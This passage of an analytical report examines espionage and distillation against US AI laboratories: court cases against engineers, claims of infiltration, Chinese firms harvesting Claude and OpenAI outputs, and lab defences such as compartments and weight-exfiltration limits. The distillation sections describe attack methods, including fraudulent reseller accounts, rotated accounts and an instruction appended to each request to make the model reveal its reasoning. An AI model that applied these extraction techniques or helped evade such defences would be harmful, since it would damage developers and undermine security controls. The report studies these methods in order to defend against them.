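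The consulate's offer was a good reason to worry that Alfozan might flee, but it is weak evidence of espionage. Saudi officials have also paid bail for Saudi students accused of ordinary crimes in the United States, some of whom then disappeared. The recruitment is ambiguous too, because Gulf employers openly hire AI engineers, and a person who wants such a job might or might not collect secrets to impress them.

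In early November, Alfozan's case came before Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case. He questioned whether Alfozan should stay in jail unless prosecutors disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge. Alfozan pleaded not guilty.

### What the two sides say about Alfozan

In a filing on 20 November, Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, asked the court to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Rizk wrote that Alfozan had no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and had let investigators search his phone. He also wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent.

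Prosecutors replied three days later with their most serious claims so far, reported in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They said his computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. He had allegedly sorted the files by date, renamed them according to their contents and made AI transcripts of some. He also appeared to have uploaded at least some of the recordings to Dropbox. A photograph on his phone showed a confidential document about a "strategic partnership" between OpenAI and another company. Prosecutors said he also communicated frequently with people affiliated with the Saudi government during the same period.

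These claims are compatible with much of what the defence says. Prosecutors say only that many of the recordings discuss "what may be trade secrets". They have not charged him with theft, which would require proof of what he meant to do with them. Contact with officials is also not enough to make someone a foreign agent under the law used against Abouammo. Prosecutors answer that the defence is wrong to treat the investigation as finished.

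If Alfozan installed the device about 28 September, it cannot have recorded meetings throughout the month, so most of the recordings must have come from another device or from an earlier installation that nobody noticed. It also matters whether he took part in the meetings, because federal law generally allows people to record their own conversations unless they do it to commit a crime or a civil wrong, though California usually requires everyone's consent. Recordings of meetings he took part in would therefore be weaker evidence for the federal charge than recordings of executives who did not know he was listening.

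If the recordings are what prosecutors say, they could be more useful to a competitor than most gossip. A recording keeps the exact figures and conditions that people forget when they retell a conversation, and the transcripts would let someone search dozens of meetings for a single word. Prosecutors say the meetings covered OpenAI's partnerships and capabilities, among other subjects. A listener might learn when the company expects to have more computing power, or what its next model can do. Executives may discuss training methods too, but engineers' meetings would cover them in more detail.

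Tse approved Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond on 24 November, despite prosecutors' objections. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, says Alfozan would have to wear an ankle monitor. It adds that he is a venture partner at a Saudi investment firm that also lists a prince as a partner. Nobody has accused the prince of anything. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

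### How the cases compare

| | Ding | Alfozan |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Authorised, through his work on data-centre software | Employee, but allegedly not allowed to use the conference room |
| Material | 1,255 documents, 105 of them alleged trade secrets | Allegedly dozens of recordings and a photographed document |
| Detection | Tip from outside Google | OpenAI staff found a device |
| Delay | About 19 months after the first upload | About two days after the alleged installation |
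| Charges | Seven counts of theft, seven of economic espionage | One count of eavesdropping |
| Result | Theft convictions under appeal, acquitted of espionage | Not guilty plea, awaiting trial |
| Proven link to a state | None | None |

OpenAI noticed much sooner than Google did, partly because the methods differed. A recorder stands out in a room, while Ding's uploads were a few hundred among millions of daily file transfers. If Alfozan was secretly recording meetings from the beginning of September, as prosecutors suggest, OpenAI took about four weeks to notice, not two days.

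Public evidence of a foreign government's role is weaker in both cases than it was against Abouammo, who took gifts and money from a Saudi official. Prosecutors have not shown that any government paid Ding or Alfozan for information. Ding was looking for state customers and investors after he had copied the files, and the only publicly known Saudi offer of money to Alfozan is the consulate's offer to pay his bond.

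### Other prosecutions

There have been few other cases of this kind since 2025. In February 2026, according to press reports, federal prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice, but not economic espionage. The engineers allegedly stole trade secrets about processors from Google and other companies and transferred some of the files to Iran. The case mainly concerns phone chips rather than the training of AI models.

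Prosecutors have been more active against illegal exports of AI hardware. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions charges against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China, and the detention of an Nvidia employee in Taiwan in a smuggling investigation. Smuggled chips give a buyer computing power but do not reveal how a laboratory trains its models.

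Economic espionage has also been hard to prosecute outside AI. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned steel group accused of obtaining an American company's method for making white pigment. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley, says that a criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result against a foreign competitor, and suggests civil lawsuits and economic measures as alternatives.

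## How far espionage has reached the laboratories and what it gained

No court has found that a foreign government had a source inside a leading AI laboratory, but several people who have worked in or around the laboratories are confident that China has one. Even if they are right, the source may have been of little use. A spy in the sales department could stay for years without learning a training method, and a rival could catch up without spies by reading papers and querying commercial models. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show whether foreign services have people inside the laboratories and whether those people have changed the competition.

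### What the claims of infiltration rest on

The best-known figure is the 90 percent that Jacob Coxon gave to the entrepreneur Patrick Bet-David on a podcast in October 2026. World Journal notes that Coxon had spent three years on the main stage of model training at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he knew the work a spy would want to learn about. According to the news site Infobae, he said colleagues talked about spies, sometimes as a joke. He accused nobody by name, rejected stereotypes about Chinese people and said he did not want a witch hunt. He admitted he was not a specialist in security procedures. Paul Triolo called the claim very irresponsible, which is fair in one respect, since Coxon offered no evidence that anyone could check.

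The figure is also consistent with a small number of spies. Suppose both companies have 5,000 employees, each with an independent one-in-1,700 chance of being a spy. The probability that both companies have at least one spy is then about 90 percent. Each would have about three spies on average, and more than 99.9 percent of the staff would not be spies.

In March 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said he was sure people were trying to steal algorithmic secrets and thought they might be succeeding, according to TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*. He described no case, and Anthropic declined to comment further.

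The most detailed claims come from Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI. In 2024 they reported that laboratory insiders claimed foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. One researcher told them about a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". In 2025, after interviewing more than 100 specialists, they called all the leading American laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. Their sources were mostly anonymous and varied a lot in what they knew.

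Some of the accounts are first-hand. The brothers say they themselves were receiving updates on unpublished training runs in 2020, when they were independent researchers. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone copy the company's most valuable weights unnoticed. He said managers left the flaws unaddressed for months. OpenAI told Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that the claims "appear outdated". If accurate, these accounts show that secrets were poorly protected, but not that a spy took advantage.

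Other accounts reached the brothers second-hand. Officials and data-centre operators told them about an attack on an American company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. A former senior intelligence official told them that unpublished Google research had ended up with university students in China. Another former official described Chinese students at Berkeley who panicked during a power cut because they had to check in at set times or their families would suffer. The official had apparently heard this from counterintelligence staff, who had heard it from a dormitory assistant. The story passed through at least three people before it reached the report, and it did not involve an AI laboratory.

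The claim that the laboratories are almost certainly penetrated rests mainly on the judgement of a former defence official with counterintelligence experience. The brothers go further, advising readers to assume that China's government already knows every algorithmic secret the American laboratories have. That assumption is sensible for designing defences, where too much pessimism does little harm, but it is a poor estimate of what has happened. The brothers acknowledge that they have no specific information about which Chinese companies received the secrets. They also write that Ding, a former Google engineer, passed stolen secrets to Chinese firms, but prosecutors never showed this at his trial.

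Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave Perrigo a simpler argument. He pointed out that criminal gangs had recently broken into Nvidia, and that China's intelligence services are far more capable. This is probably the best reason to expect that some state has successfully spied on a laboratory, but it doesn't show which laboratory lost what.

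### Why few prosecutions prove little

A spy appears in court only if someone notices him and the authorities bring charges. Suppose *N* spies are active, *d* is the yearly chance of noticing each one, and *c* is the chance that public charges follow. About *N* × *d* × *c* new cases will then reach court each year. One case every two years could therefore come from two spies, with *d* and *c* both at 50 percent, or from 50 spies, with *d* at 5 percent and *c* at 20 percent.

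A few years without an espionage conviction are weak evidence that an AI company has no spies. Investigators may leave a known spy alone because a trial could reveal how they found him, or because he may lead them to others if he suspects nothing. The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, had armed guards and government vetting, but the public did not learn about some of its spies for decades. After the project, codebreakers read Soviet cables that pointed to Theodore Hall. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but no one ever charged him, partly because using the cables in court would have exposed the codebreaking, and the public learned about him only in the 1990s. Another source, George Koval, remained unknown to the public until Vladimir Putin honoured him in 2007, and historians identified a fourth spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019.

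Companies could test their detection by having trusted employees copy marked files the way Ding did. If the security team caught 18 out of 20, the small number of known cases would be reassuring, but if it caught only two, that number would be almost no evidence that theft is rare.

Comparing separate ways of finding spies would also help estimate how many there are. Suppose monitoring software identifies six, and tips from outsiders independently identify five. If three people are on both lists, the tips identified half of the six found by the software, so the five people on the tip list are probably about half of all the spies, which makes about ten in total. If only one person is on both lists, the estimate rises to 30. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It misses anyone skilled enough to avoid both kinds of detection, and with such small numbers it gives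 only a rough answer.

The best evidence of what espionage gained usually comes from the side that did the spying. In 1981 and 1982 a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence thousands of documents about the Soviet theft of Western technology, including what Moscow had asked for and received. A similar source could settle the question for AI, as could an engineer at a Chinese company who described receiving a rival's secrets from the state. No one is known to have come forward in this way, but someone who received such material might not know where it came from.

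### How far behind Chinese models are

The effect on competition is easier to study, because anyone can test the models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was eight points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

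Epoch AI compared open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, although most of the strongest open models are Chinese. In its data, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The K2.6 score is quite uncertain, with a plausible range of 148 to 159.

Other tests suggest a longer delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity as of October, and about seven months in following furniture assembly from photographs. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, perhaps because developers prepare for the public tests. However, private testers often run Chinese models through outside providers, which may make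 the models perform worse. Open models must be even further behind what American laboratories have built but not released.

Chinese models are nevertheless close enough to compete for customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, but that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich.

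Chinese developers could be several months behind American ones with or without espionage. Even if they knew every American secret, they could lag because they had fewer chips or needed time to turn a secret into a working model. Published research and their own ideas could also keep them this close without any of those secrets.

### What each explanation would leave behind

| Explanation | Expected trace |
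|---|---|
| Published research | The rival starts using a method soon after a paper describes it |
| Skilled staff | Improvements follow particular people from one employer to another |
| Distillation | The American company sees floods of similar queries, and the rival's model picks up its habits |
| Computing power | Scores rise with chip purchases and the size of training runs |
| Independent discovery | Earlier papers, small experiments and failed attempts lead up to the method |
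| Espionage | An unpublished method appears with no such history, down to arbitrary details |

Computing power alone cannot explain Kimi K2.5's performance. According to Epoch AI's data, Moonshot trained the model with about 5.8 × 10^24 calculations, roughly an eleventh of the 6.6 × 10^25 used for GPT-5, which came out nearly six months earlier and scored only two points higher. Six months of ordinary progress in methods would reduce the computing needed by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4, which leaves a factor of about five to seven unexplained.

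Stolen methods could account for some of that difference, but so could distillation or good engineering. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and the true difference may be smaller. Mertens and colleagues found much larger differences in efficiency among developers of smaller models, so a sevenfold difference is not suspicious in itself. Skilled staff and published research also helped. Most of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work, so returning engineers cannot explain all of the difference.

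Espionage is hard to tell apart from independent discovery from outside, because a company that works in secret may leave no public history either way. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared successes, because two teams may independently find the best learning rate but are unlikely to make the same error in the same place. When Cisco sued Huawei in 2003 over the software in Huawei's routers, it pointed to bugs that appeared in both companies' code. Nobody has published a comparable match between the training code of an American AI laboratory and that of a Chinese one.

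### Distillation

Distillation, which trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, has left far more evidence than spying. Answers that include the stronger model's reasoning are especially valuable because they show the weaker model how to work through a problem. The stronger model can also grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

Chinese researchers have openly described using distillation. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In 2024 the team selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

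American companies began publishing detailed accusations in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and harvested its models' answers, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude to three companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

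Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, similar observations by other companies. It said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched data from others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This evidence is stronger than a resemblance between two models' answers, but Anthropic has not published the logs. Anthropic also competes with these companies and argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China.

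By the autumn Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the new totals:

| Company | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | over 3.4 million | June and July |

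Anthropic said Alibaba had added to each request a fixed instruction that made Claude reveal its reasoning before answering, and had used the results to train three versions of Qwen. Z.ai rotated 273 accounts and cleaned up the reasoning it collected. It first tried to extract the cyber skills of Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, but found it too well defended and switched to an older model.

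Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also forwarded their customers' questions to Claude. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 in ten days through 5,380 accounts and presented Claude's answers as its own. This let an American company see what people in China were asking. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describes how someone, probably in the Chinese military, asked whether a person tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Anthropic also received working passwords for a Russian government database.

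DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples when it distilled R1 into smaller models in 2025. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to it would have been a modest addition. The July campaign amounted to more than 860,000 exchanges a day, although many may have been useless for training.

On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. OpenAI said it had found related activity among more than 15,000 users and linked the core group to Moonshot. Moonshot has previously denied using distillation to develop its models. Anonymous sources later claimed that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but these claims remain unconfirmed.

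The American government made its strongest accusation in a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They inferred its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of queries reflects a company's effort and doesn't show how much its model improved, and the Chinese government could have known about the campaigns without directing them.

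The advisory also has a problem with dates. The agencies list Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the three. DeepSeek later updated both models, which may explain part of the list, but Sonnet 4.5 was not released until September 2025, after the period the agencies give.

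China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The technique is common, but the reply does not address the fraudulent accounts. The Straits Times reports that Chinese officials had told American negotiators in July that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. Beijing's published policies encourage distillation for industry but do not tell companies to use American models.

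People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

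New defences against distillation may help show how much it has contributed to Chinese models' progress. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that the defences had cut the amount of data collected by distillers by 90 to 99 percent, according to IBTimes UK. If Chinese models keep improving at the same rate, distillation was probably less important than the American official believed. But the evidence will be inconclusive if the companies have switched to distilling OpenAI's models, as anonymous sources claim.

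### DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1

OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, but DeepSeek previewed a similar model only ten weeks after o1's release. This could look like a leak to a suspicious observer.

DeepSeek's papers suggest another explanation. In February 2024, seven months before o1, the company published a reinforcement-learning method called group relative policy optimisation. A model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The method uses fewer computing resources because it does not need a second large model to predict scores. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported applying it to its V3 base model with problems whose answers a program could check. On a mathematics competition, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6 to 71 percent without any examples of human reasoning.

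The R1 paper also describes DeepSeek's failed attempts to grade each step of the model's reasoning and to search through many possible next steps, as chess programs do. Outsiders trying to guess how o1 worked had widely suggested both methods. A team with OpenAI's recipe would have had less reason to spend time on them, though it might have tested them anyway. Moonshot published an approach similar to R1's in the same month, so more than one team had found that a simple method worked.

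After R1's release, Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate a competitor's achievement. OpenAI also said it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. Both statements can be true, because a company can discover a training method itself and still take some of its data from a rival. DeepSeek has denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples into R1's training data, but acknowledged that the web pages used for its base model may have contained text generated by OpenAI's models.

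None of this rules out a leak. DeepSeek might have heard that reinforcement learning was working at OpenAI and pursued its own version with more confidence. But it already had what it needed, and every developer could see from o1's launch that the approach was worth trying, so the resemblance between the two models is not evidence of spying.

### What atomic spies saved the Soviet Union

Historians can estimate how much espionage helped the Soviet atomic bomb project because they know much of what the spies passed on and what the recipients did with it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the British and American projects, supplied the most important material. In 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, including its dimensions and the arrangement of explosives that compressed its core. Theodore Hall and an Army machinist, David Greenglass, independently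 passed on information about the same design, which helped the Soviets check Fuchs's description.

The first Soviet bomb, which exploded on 29 August 1949, was essentially a copy of the American one. The Soviets' own design, lighter and nearly twice as powerful, was ready for a test in September 1951. This suggests that without spies they would have tested their first bomb about two years later, although by 1951 the team had learned a lot from building the copy. A committee of the US Congress estimated in 1951 that espionage had saved the Soviets at least 18 months, and David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), put the saving at one to two years.

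The saving was limited because a bomb needs plutonium as well as a design. The Soviet Union had little uranium at first and had to find and mine it, then build reactors and a plant to extract the plutonium. Suppose the design would have been ready in 1951 without spies and was ready in 1947 with them, while the plutonium was ready in 1949 either way. Spying would then have brought the bomb forward by only two years, from 1951 to 1949, even though the design was ready four years earlier.

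The supply of chips may limit the value of stolen AI secrets, much as the supply of plutonium limited the value of the stolen bomb design. But a better training method also reduces the number of chips a developer needs, so the two are less separate than design and plutonium were. AI secrets also lose their value much faster. Fuchs's description was still useful four years later, whereas a four-year-old AI training recipe would be worse than published methods. The Soviets needed one working bomb, however they got it, while AI companies have to keep improving their models to stay competitive.

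The Soviet project also had a single scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, who read the intelligence and steered his colleagues without always telling them where an idea came from. China has many competing AI developers, so a Chinese intelligence service with a secret from OpenAI would have to choose which of them to help, and sharing it with more companies would mean more engineers who might talk.

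The committee made its estimate after Fuchs had confessed, and Holloway could also draw on accounts by Russians who had worked on the bomb. There is no comparable confession or insider account for AI, and nobody knows when a Chinese laboratory would have reached a given capability without help. Any figure for the months that spies have saved China's AI developers is therefore a guess.

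## Compartments, monitoring and vetting inside laboratories

A laboratory has to choose its defences without knowing whether it employs a spy or how much harm a spy has done. It can limit who knows each secret, teach staff to recognise approaches from foreign intelligence, monitor what they copy and check their backgrounds. These measures mainly affect honest employees, so they reduce work and trust as well as costing money.

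### Compartments

Compartmentalisation means limiting each secret to the people whose work requires it. The laboratory puts a project's code, documents and chat channels behind a separate permission, and a manager "reads in" each new member. Members may not discuss the project with anyone outside it, even casually. People cannot reveal what they do not know, so compartments limit what recruiters, friendly strangers and indiscreet flatmates can learn from any one employee.

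OpenAI calls its system of compartments "tenting". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarises a *Financial Times* article based on unnamed people close to the company, describes teams kept apart from each other's code, data and conversations. OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas and disconnected some systems from outside networks. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that while OpenAI was developing o1 under the name Strawberry, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space.

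The system seems to have worked in part, since the Strawberry document that Reuters obtained did not explain the method. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, OpenAI had been tightening security since 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released its rival model in January 2025. However, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which a customer can do by querying the finished product, so a tent would not prevent it.

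In the earlier example of a 1 percent yearly chance per person, cutting the group from 100 people to 10 lowers the risk of a leak from 63 to 10 percent. But a smaller group is also less likely to find mistakes. Suppose each person who can read a piece of training code has a 2 percent chance of noticing a particular error in it. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 87 percent with 100 readers and 18 percent with 10.

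Secrecy nearly caused a serious accident in the Manhattan Project. Workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing enriched uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because the army had not told them enough about the material to recognise the danger. The physicist Richard Feynman had to go there and explain it. Los Alamos let its scientists talk much more freely, which helped them solve problems quickly but also helped Klaus Fuchs learn more than his job required.

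Compartments also lead to duplicated work, because two teams that cannot compare notes may both run the same failed experiment. One person told the *Financial Times* that at OpenAI "you either had everything or nothing" at first, though the company later began giving people access to information on particular subjects. *AI Integrity* (2026), which is about preventing sabotage of AI models, suggests giving the different stages of data filtering to different teams, so that no insider understands the whole process. It acknowledges that compartmentalisation has drawbacks, and that many security measures slow work so much that companies do not adopt them.

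A rough calculation shows when a compartment is worth having. Suppose a secret is worth $56 million to a rival, the value of one of ten ordinary improvements on a $1 billion run, and the laboratory loses as much as the rival gains. Cutting the group who know it from 100 people to 10 prevents a leak about 53 percent of the time. If only one leak in 20 reaches someone able to use it, the expected saving is about $1.5 million a year, far less than the cost of a single duplicated $20 million experiment. If every leak reaches a capable rival, the saving is about $30 million and the compartment pays for itself. The decision therefore depends largely on how often gossip reaches a competitor, which nobody has measured. For a discovery as important as reasoning models, a compartment makes sense on almost any assumption.

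### Training and searches

OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office and to put filters on their screens before working on public transport, according to Mint. The company often repeats this advice on its internal chat system. The logo makes it easy for a stranger to pick out someone worth talking to, and the filter stops the next passenger from reading the screen. These precautions cost almost nothing and are aimed at elicitation and eavesdropping, which leave no trace in computer logs.

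It is unclear whether such training changes behaviour. The closest good evidence concerns phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025) reports an eight-month experiment on more than 19,500 hospital employees in San Diego. Trained employees failed the phishing tests only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. A conversation at a playground is harder to simulate than an email, and no laboratory has published a comparable test.

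Training may be useful mainly for the reports it prompts from employees. If three employees independently report friendly approaches from the same stranger, the security team can see a pattern that no single employee could. This works only if employees feel safe reporting odd conversations, including ones in which they said too much.

Searching rooms guards against hidden microphones. Radio detectors can find a device that transmits, but staff usually have to find a recorder that doesn't transmit by hand, as they did with the one at OpenAI. A weekly search has only a two in seven chance of catching a device that is in place for two days. Searches also miss employees' own phones, the most common recorders in any office. Governments ban phones from their buildings for classified work. A laboratory could ban them from its most sensitive meetings, but staff would find an office-wide ban a nuisance.

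### What monitoring can and cannot see

Access logs record who opened, copied or sent each file, and software flags behaviour that is unusual for that person or job. An engineer who downloads 500 documents from projects he has never worked on will stand out if someone has time to read the alert. Google had logged Ding's first uploads, but found them only after an outsider's tip.

Access logs are almost useless for detecting secrets passed on in conversation. If an engineer reads a document she needs for her work and then describes it to a friend over dinner, the log records only her authorised access. If the secret later turns up at a competitor, the laboratory can use the log to list the people who opened the document, but that list includes everyone who read it for legitimate reasons and leaves out anyone who heard about it in a meeting.

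A company can narrow the list of possible leakers by giving each reader a slightly different copy. Elon Musk has said that Tesla once caught a leaker by varying the spaces between sentences in an email. Using either one or two spaces in each of eight places gives 2^8 = 256 distinguishable versions. The method identifies someone who forwards the text, but not someone who paraphrases it.

Model weights are easier to guard than knowledge of how a model was trained. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to copy out, which gives the security team time to notice. A 500-word description of a training method, at about three kilobytes, would take a few thousandths of a second. Anthropic also began requiring a second person's approval for some access to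 the weights, but such a rule can't prevent an engineer from describing a training method in conversation.

AI assistants inside laboratories can help both investigators and malicious insiders. OpenAI said it had used its own models to work out who planted the recorder. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that such models increase the harm a malicious insider can do. An assistant that can search every team's documents could summarise a project in seconds for someone who would otherwise have needed days of suspicious browsing. Laboratories therefore need to limit the assistant to documents the user is allowed to see, and to check that the limit works.

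Monitoring can do harm even when it finds nothing, because employees who think the company reads their messages may move awkward conversations to personal phones, where the security team cannot see them without the owner's cooperation.

### RAND's five security levels

The best-known scale for judging a laboratory's defences comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It defines each level by the strongest attacker the defences would probably stop.

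| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources RAND had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | About 10 people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state services | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
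| 5 | The top-priority operations of those services | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The report was about weights, and much of its advice, such as keeping all copies on a few well-guarded systems and limiting the ways to reach them, relies on weights being large files that very few people need to handle. A company could follow that advice and still discuss its training methods freely in meetings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses almost the same example, a company with strong security for its products and weak security for its trade secrets, to show how an inspection can mislead.

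Others have since tried to fill the gap. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judged that security for algorithmic secrets was probably more neglected than security for weights, and listed the cost of protecting them as an open research question. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then extended the five levels to algorithmic insights in a RAND report. They argue that practical steps can greatly reduce the risk of losing these insights, and that the measures for the lower levels are close to ordinary good practice, which most leading developers may already have in place. Levels 4 and 5 are more difficult because the attacker can spend years befriending an engineer.

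*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a first set of requirements for the top level. The effort behind it includes, among the things it aims to protect, research and software that would help an adversary build a comparable model. It also sorts jobs into five grades of sensitivity, with stricter vetting and monitoring at each higher grade. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists personnel as one of five areas for a national programme, along with hardware, software, buildings and support shared across them. The 2024 report, which Nevo helped write, concentrated on files and machines, so the attention to personnel widens the scope.

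Specialists disagree about how urgent the human side of security is. Participants in the workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put human intelligence gathering at the top of their concerns. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank work on AI security in general. The ten most important areas included protected hardware and systems for sharing information about threats, but not better staff vetting. Some of the people behind that agenda disclose that they work for companies that sell security services. Technical fixes are also easier to specify and fund than changes in how people talk to their friends.

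### What an employer may check

Vetting means checking a person's background, finances and foreign ties before or while they have access to secrets. Márquez, in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Is Reigniting an Old Concern*, cites a *Financial Times* report that Google and OpenAI have tightened their screening of recruits. Some companies use a tool called Strider, which gathers information on how foreign intelligence services try to recruit scientists. If a candidate's name comes up, the employer may look more closely at their family and financial ties. Márquez warns that such checks can go further than the law allows.

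A private employer in the United States may confirm a candidate's identity, degrees and previous jobs, and search court records. If it hires an outside firm to do this, federal law requires it to get the candidate's written permission and to show them the report before turning them down because of it. Most private employers may not give applicants lie detector tests. In California, most employers must make a conditional job offer before asking about criminal convictions. The state also forbids credit checks for most jobs, except those with access to trade secrets, so a laboratory can generally run them on researchers but not on receptionists.

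These checks are better at catching invented degrees than spies. A source whom a foreign service recruits after university has a real degree and references, and no check at hiring can find someone recruited after being hired, as Abouammo was. A private company also has no access to the government's secret files, which an investigation for a government clearance can use along with interviews with neighbours.

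The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more staff to discriminate by national origin, which includes ancestry. A laboratory may not reject an engineer because she was born in Iran or her parents are Chinese, and it may not question only Chinese-born candidates about relatives abroad. Even a rule that applies to everyone can be unlawful if it excludes one group far more often than others and the job does not require the rule.

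Immigration law separately forbids employers with four or more staff from discriminating by citizenship status against American citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. This protection does not cover workers on temporary visas such as the H-1B, though some non-citizens have sued over similar treatment under an 1866 civil rights law. Using a citizenship rule to disguise ethnic discrimination is illegal in any case.

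An employer may insist on citizenship when a law, regulation or government contract requires it, but not because its own managers consider the work important to national security. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company had improperly required permanent residents to show foreign passports for export-control checks.

A laboratory can more safely ask everyone in a sensitive job the same questions about conduct: whether they work for anyone else, own a company, or receive money from a foreign government or university. These questions also fit the known cases better than a question about birthplace, since Ding had two undeclared companies and Charles Lieber had an undeclared contract. Both might have lied if asked, but an employer that can prove an employee lied has clear grounds to act.

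### Five sources among 5,000 staff

Take the earlier example of a laboratory with 5,000 employees, five of whom are sources for a foreign service. Suppose a check flags 90 percent of sources and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It will flag

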